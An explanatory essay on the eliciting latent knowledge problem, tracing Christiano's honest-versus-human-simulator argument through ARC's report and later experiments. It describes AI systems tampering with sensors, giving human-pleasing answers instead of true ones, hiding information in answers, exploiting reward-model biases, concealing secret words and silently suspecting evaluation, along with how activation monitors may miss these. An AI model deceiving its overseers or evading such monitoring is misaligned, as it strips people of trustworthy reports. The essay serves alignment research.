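Even the intended map loses information. If the AI represents tiny machines that the human has no concept of, c has to leave them out, and their effects look like chance to the human. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he came to think it was probably manageable and worried more about corrupted observations. He reasoned that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences that people do understand. For example, if the machines slightly biased random events in people's brains towards making more paperclips, the AI could report the bias without explaining the machines.

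### Why the indirect map may be shorter

Specifying HumanAnswer requires the two world models and the rules for reading off answers. Specifying IntendedAnswer also requires c, which could be very complicated. Christiano therefore checked whether the two-headed scheme would offset this extra complexity. Under the scheme, the good model specifies the AI's world model with the human left out, then c and the rules for answering. It then fills in a human whose predicted answers agree with IntendedAnswer. The bad model specifies the same incomplete world model and the same rules, but not c. It fills in both the human and the human's world model, requiring that the human's answers agree with HumanAnswer and that the human's world model be consistent with the AI's, since both describe the same world.

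Most of these parts cancel. The good model still has to specify c, and the bad model has to specify the human's world model, though requiring consistency with the AI's world model can shorten that specification. Once the AI's world model and c are given, they largely determine the human's world model, so choosing c is an indirect way of choosing it. Which model is shorter depends on whether the actual human world model is more probable when chosen directly or through c. If people learn roughly by looking for simple models that predict their experience well, a simplicity prior over world models is close to ideal, and there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen c to do as well. Christiano concluded that the bad model could plausibly be shorter, in which case the scheme would fail even if it worked exactly as designed.

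The Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead, provides a case that one could write as code. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, written after a week's work with Christiano on the mismatch problem, describes people who see only how many cells are live in each square of ten million by ten million. They distinguish stable patterns ("still life"), churning patterns ("soup") and small moving patterns called gliders. The AI models every cell. If an adversary converted part of a protective wall of still life into soup that keeps its cell count constant, HumanAnswer would report an intact wall because the counts hadn't changed, even though the AI's world model would represent the soup in full.

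In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues used a similar world to compare the lengths of IntendedAnswer and HumanAnswer. The people in this world recognise a few objects by size and behaviour. One object covers five cells and moves diagonally, another covers 13 and moves in a straight line along the grid, and "active" regions occasionally turn into or emit such objects. To find the probability that an object is at some place and time, IntendedAnswer looks up the object's exact cell pattern and adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the pattern at that place and time. HumanAnswer converts each cell history into counts and applies the people's rules for how objects behave.

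The main difference in length is therefore between the table of cell patterns and the rules of behaviour. A pattern of 100 by 100 cells takes 10,000 bits to write out cell by cell, and one of 200 by 200 takes 40,000. The rule that the object moves diagonally at a certain speed may be just as short for the large pattern as for the small one. Christiano and colleagues argue that the patterns grow linearly with the number of cells and the rules more slowly, so IntendedAnswer can be longer than HumanAnswer for large enough objects. IntendedAnswer may also take more computing time for such objects, because it has to match every cell while people's observations become coarser as the objects grow. In 2020 Christiano had expected the opposite, that honesty would take slightly less computation than strategic answering. The comparison of lengths assumes that the patterns don't compress. A large pattern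 built from repeated parts could have a short description, which would reduce HumanAnswer's advantage.

Christiano himself had doubts about the argument. He didn't believe people actually reason the way his formulas describe, and he was not very confident that IntendedAnswer is the more complex procedure. Perhaps c could constrain the human's world model enough to offset its own complexity, as the translation rules were supposed to do in the original scheme. The outcome also depends on how developers score answers. HumanAnswer usually spreads its probability over more possibilities, so a score that penalised uncertainty could favour IntendedAnswer. But a model could report whichever probabilities it expected to score best. Christiano thought that would be about as simple as HumanAnswer, and no other model could get a higher expected score.

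He also looked for properties that would distinguish c from the indirect map. A history in which a hacked camera shows a perfect cat is close to one in which the hack leaves a visible glitch. The intended map takes both to hacked cameras, while the indirect map takes the first to a real cat and the second to something quite different. So training might favour maps that take similar histories to similar histories. Christiano couldn't make this work, because it requires a measure of similarity inside the AI's world model, and the easiest way to get one is to translate histories into the human's model with the indirect map and compare them there. The Game of Life write-up describes a related failure, in which the map is trained so that translating a state and then predicting the next one gives the same result as predicting first and then translating. A map that takes every state to an empty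 grid passes this test perfectly.

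## How the problem became eliciting latent knowledge, and what experiments show

The mismatch between an AI's description of the world and a human's became the central difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault's machinery in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. Its *predictor* takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people, but some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast the video correctly. The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a head that shares the predictor's computation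 and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. As in the naive training strategy, they train the reporter on scenes that people can fully understand.

The predictor might record what is at every position in space, while the human thinks of the diamond only as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's record and checks which of these descriptions fits. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a human would conclude, and reports that.

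These are the intended and instrumental models of the 2021 post under new names, with the predictor replacing the world model. The word "head" is used differently here, since one head outputs the video and the other is the reporter, whereas both heads in the two-headed scheme answered questions.

### A reporter that models people by itself

The more important change is to the explanation of why imitation is easy to learn. In the post, the world model already contained a model of the labellers, so the instrumental model only had to look up their answers. An appendix to the ELK report cites the post and drops this assumption. Even if developers stopped the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people, the reporter could still learn its own model of them, and that might be simpler than honest translation. This counterexample needs fewer assumptions and applies in any domain. Christiano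 and colleagues considered the change a small step forward.

Even without the ready-made model of people, the direct translator, which answers honestly, can be more complex than the human simulator. The simulator has to specify the human's whole model of the world, while the translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But the translator can keep growing with the predictor, while the simulator's length depends only on the human's model. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and solid objects from molecules. Enough such layers would make it longer than the simulator. The authors admitted that this example isn't realistic and can't be extended forever, but they thought translation might already be complex for existing networks.

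Better labels don't guarantee an honest reporter either. In the report, Christiano's second labelling process becomes a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. Suppose this person exploits one of a hundred software vulnerabilities, and the observer thinks only of others. A reporter that imitates the observer will answer wrongly, but one that checks all hundred will answer correctly while still reasoning entirely in human terms. That reporter will fail later, when an attack relies on physics that no human understands.

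*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a penalty on computing time as more promising. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, and the direct translator can reuse that work, while the human simulator has to draw its own conclusions from the video. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough to answer in human terms, but the report could not rule out a dataset hard enough to preserve it.

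### Double duty, and the reporter that memorises

The two-headed scheme used the translation rules to narrow down the people in the world model, so that the bits used to specify the rules would reduce the number needed elsewhere. The ELK report applies the same idea to the predictor. Given the human's model of the world, a dictionary between that model and the predictor gives a lot of information about the predictor. The reporter's parameters can then define the reporter and also help define the predictor.

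To use this, developers would penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A reporter "works" with a predictor, roughly, if its answers look plausible to a human given the predictions. With lengths in bits, the quantity to minimise is

length(reporter) + log₂(number of predictors it works with)

A direct translator works with few predictors, because it outputs gibberish if the concepts it needs are stored anywhere other than where it reads them, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Suppose the translator takes 50,000 bits to specify and works with 2^(M − 40,000) predictors, while the simulator takes 20,000 bits and works with 2ᴹ. Adding the bits needed to pick out one of those predictors gives a total of M + 10,000 for the translator and M + 20,000 for the simulator. The translator's total is lower by 10,000 bits, which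 favors honesty.

The counterexample is a human simulator that has memorised the predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check of the predictor and answers with nonsense if it finds a difference from the one it expects. It works with exactly one predictor, so its penalty is log₂ 1 = 0, and the check takes very little computation. But it needs a description of the predictor. If that takes 10,000 bits, the memorising reporter totals 30,000, while the direct translator totals at least 50,000, its own length. If the description takes a billion bits, the memorising reporter scores worse than the direct translator.

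The attack therefore works only if the predictor is short to describe but has a huge number of parts. A simulation of physics could be like this, because the same few laws govern every atom. But a real predictor would also need a lot of information to specify how the world starts out, including everything it represents about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this makes the penalty work, though they left the question open. Both reporters help equally to describe the human part of the predictor, so the translator can offset its extra length only by helping to describe the rest.

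The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Two proposals tried to repair the penalty by extending it to any reporter that developers could easily *change* into one that works with many predictors. Removing the spot check from the memorising reporter is such a change. ARC answered that training could produce a version scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled version could still be simpler than translation.

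Another family of proposals, which matters more for later experiments, rewards a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI, most often one that tries to guess the predictor's activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it runs). True answers should make the activations easier to guess. But a reporter could also help the second AI by hiding information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions no human can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Proposals that blocked the simple ways of hiding information won prizes, although ARC still described a harder version of the same counterexample.

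The ELK report expressed optimism that by the end of 2022 its authors would have come much closer to a solution, or would at least understand what made the problem difficult. Christiano was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. The contest did not produce major progress, and the Alignment Research Center found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved and offered no solution. They did confirm one of the original worries by proving, in their own formal setting, that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Their result for perfect feedback is weaker because it covers only training that does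 not favour some optimal agents over others. Real training may favour some, and experiments are needed to find out which.

### Experiments with unreliable teachers

In 2021, Christiano called for such experiments on existing language models. A test can distinguish honesty from imitation only if it uses questions that the labeller gets wrong, that the model could get right, and whose answers the experimenters can check.

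Researchers at OpenAI came close to this in 2023 with *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker one. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), the strong student avoided some of its teacher's errors and copied others. Unsupervised training on related material beforehand reliably helped it recover the true answers. The experiment separates honest answering from imitating the teacher, and the student did some of each. However, the set-up probably favours honesty more than Christiano's problem does, because imitating the teacher is harder. A language model has read an enormous amount about how people go wrong, but it has little reason to represent the mistakes of a smaller network. Also in 2023, Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models, which Friedl and colleagues describe as models with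 hidden knowledge for stress-testing elicitation methods. These models test whether researchers can get at knowledge known to be there, not which behaviour ordinary training favours.

Harris and colleagues try to use bad feedback by labelling it as bad. In their arithmetic experiment, a model with seven billion parameters judges whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum is correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earns 1 point. Accepting it earns *s* points, where *s* measures how suggestible the evaluator is and ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If *s* is spread evenly, accepting a wrong answer also earns 1 point on average, so honesty earns no more than dishonesty when the model isn't told *s*. The new method states *s* in the prompt. At test time, the prompt sets *s* to zero, a value that never occurred in training.

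The model then accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without the description and 47.6 per cent with shuffled descriptions. The 21.6 per cent is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the description in six of them. In a second experiment, on politically slanted articles, asking for an unbiased evaluator raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, although the same model scored 82.0 per cent without any slanted training.

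In ELK's terms, this method replaces the labeller with a better one. The model gives the answer it expects a strict evaluator to reward, which on one-digit sums is the correct answer. The experiment can't show how the model would answer a question that even the strictest human evaluator would get wrong.

### Training without a labeller

Another approach removes the labeller from the training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of examples itself and then fine-tune it on those labels. Their algorithm searches for the labels with the highest score

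U = αP − I

where P adds up the log probability that the model gives to each label after seeing all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises them one at a time. The contradiction count prevents trivial solutions, such as calling every statement true.

The method did as well as training on correct labels, both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and at checking solutions to school mathematics problems. When guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the model reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached about 60. These results are good evidence against simple imitation, since a model that predicted those annotators would have made their errors, and one that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on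 TruthfulQA.

These results don't show that the method finds the truth whenever the model represents it. Wen and colleagues also built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this preference, and it did no better than chance. So the method finds whichever concept is most salient to the model. Labels based on "what people would say" are also coherent, even on a question that all humans get wrong. The ELK report had considered rewarding consistency and described the same difficulty, that a bad reporter can learn to look consistent.

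*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the connection with Christiano's original argument almost explicit. It treats coherence as a preference for short descriptions, with the pretrained model as the prior. Christiano's comparison of lengths then becomes a question of whether true answers or human answers are shorter to describe for a model that learned from human text. Success on questions whose answers people already know doesn't settle which is shorter.

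### Asking the model, or reading its activations

*Split Personality Training* (2026) adds an "honest persona" to a model and asks it about the model's behaviour. The test case was a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit fictional biases in the system that scores its answers. The persona detected this exploitation with 96 per cent accuracy. When activated on an empty conversation, which it was never trained for, it often admitted to the biases and listed specific ones. An outside observer couldn't have seen the fictional biases, so predicting an observer's opinion wouldn't be enough to produce these answers. The test therefore separates honest answers from predictions of human answers better than the arithmetic experiment does. But another model generated the persona's training data, and the paper concedes that this makes some reliance on shortcuts unavoidable. The test also concerns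 the model's knowledge of its own habits, not of hidden events in the world.

Other researchers translate activations directly into text, which comes closest to building ELK's reporter. Activation Oracles, for example, are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no questions. One language model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. This is nearly the same as the prize proposal in which a reporter's answers help a second AI guess the predictor's activations.

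Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. Someone reading the same prompt might also have suspected a test, so the description alone can't show where the suspicion came from. The researchers also corroborated these cases by independent methods, which is stronger evidence.

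The counterexample from 2022 still applies. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) conjectures that rewarding reconstruction doesn't remove false claims, since a description only has to identify the activation. It cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, although simple linear classifiers were more accurate about what the same activations represented. Initial training raises a related concern. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both halves of the autoencoder first learn from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. Such a summary is what an outside reader would say about the text, so it is closer to the human simulator's answer than to the direct translator's.

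*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce false descriptions by reconstructing the source text from an activation, then having a separate model answer questions from that text alone. This may well make the answers more accurate, but this approach has the structure of a human simulator, which reasons afresh from the observations. The method would lose anything the first model had inferred that the second couldn't work out from the text.

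Comparing two models avoids part of this problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and put the difference into words, which recovered the secret for most of the models. The subtraction should remove much of what both models infer from the text, so what remains is better evidence of what only the trained model represents. However, the secret was a single word that the researchers chose, and they had the original model for comparison.

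Anthropic's interpretability team has its own practical reasons for reading activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, and the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.
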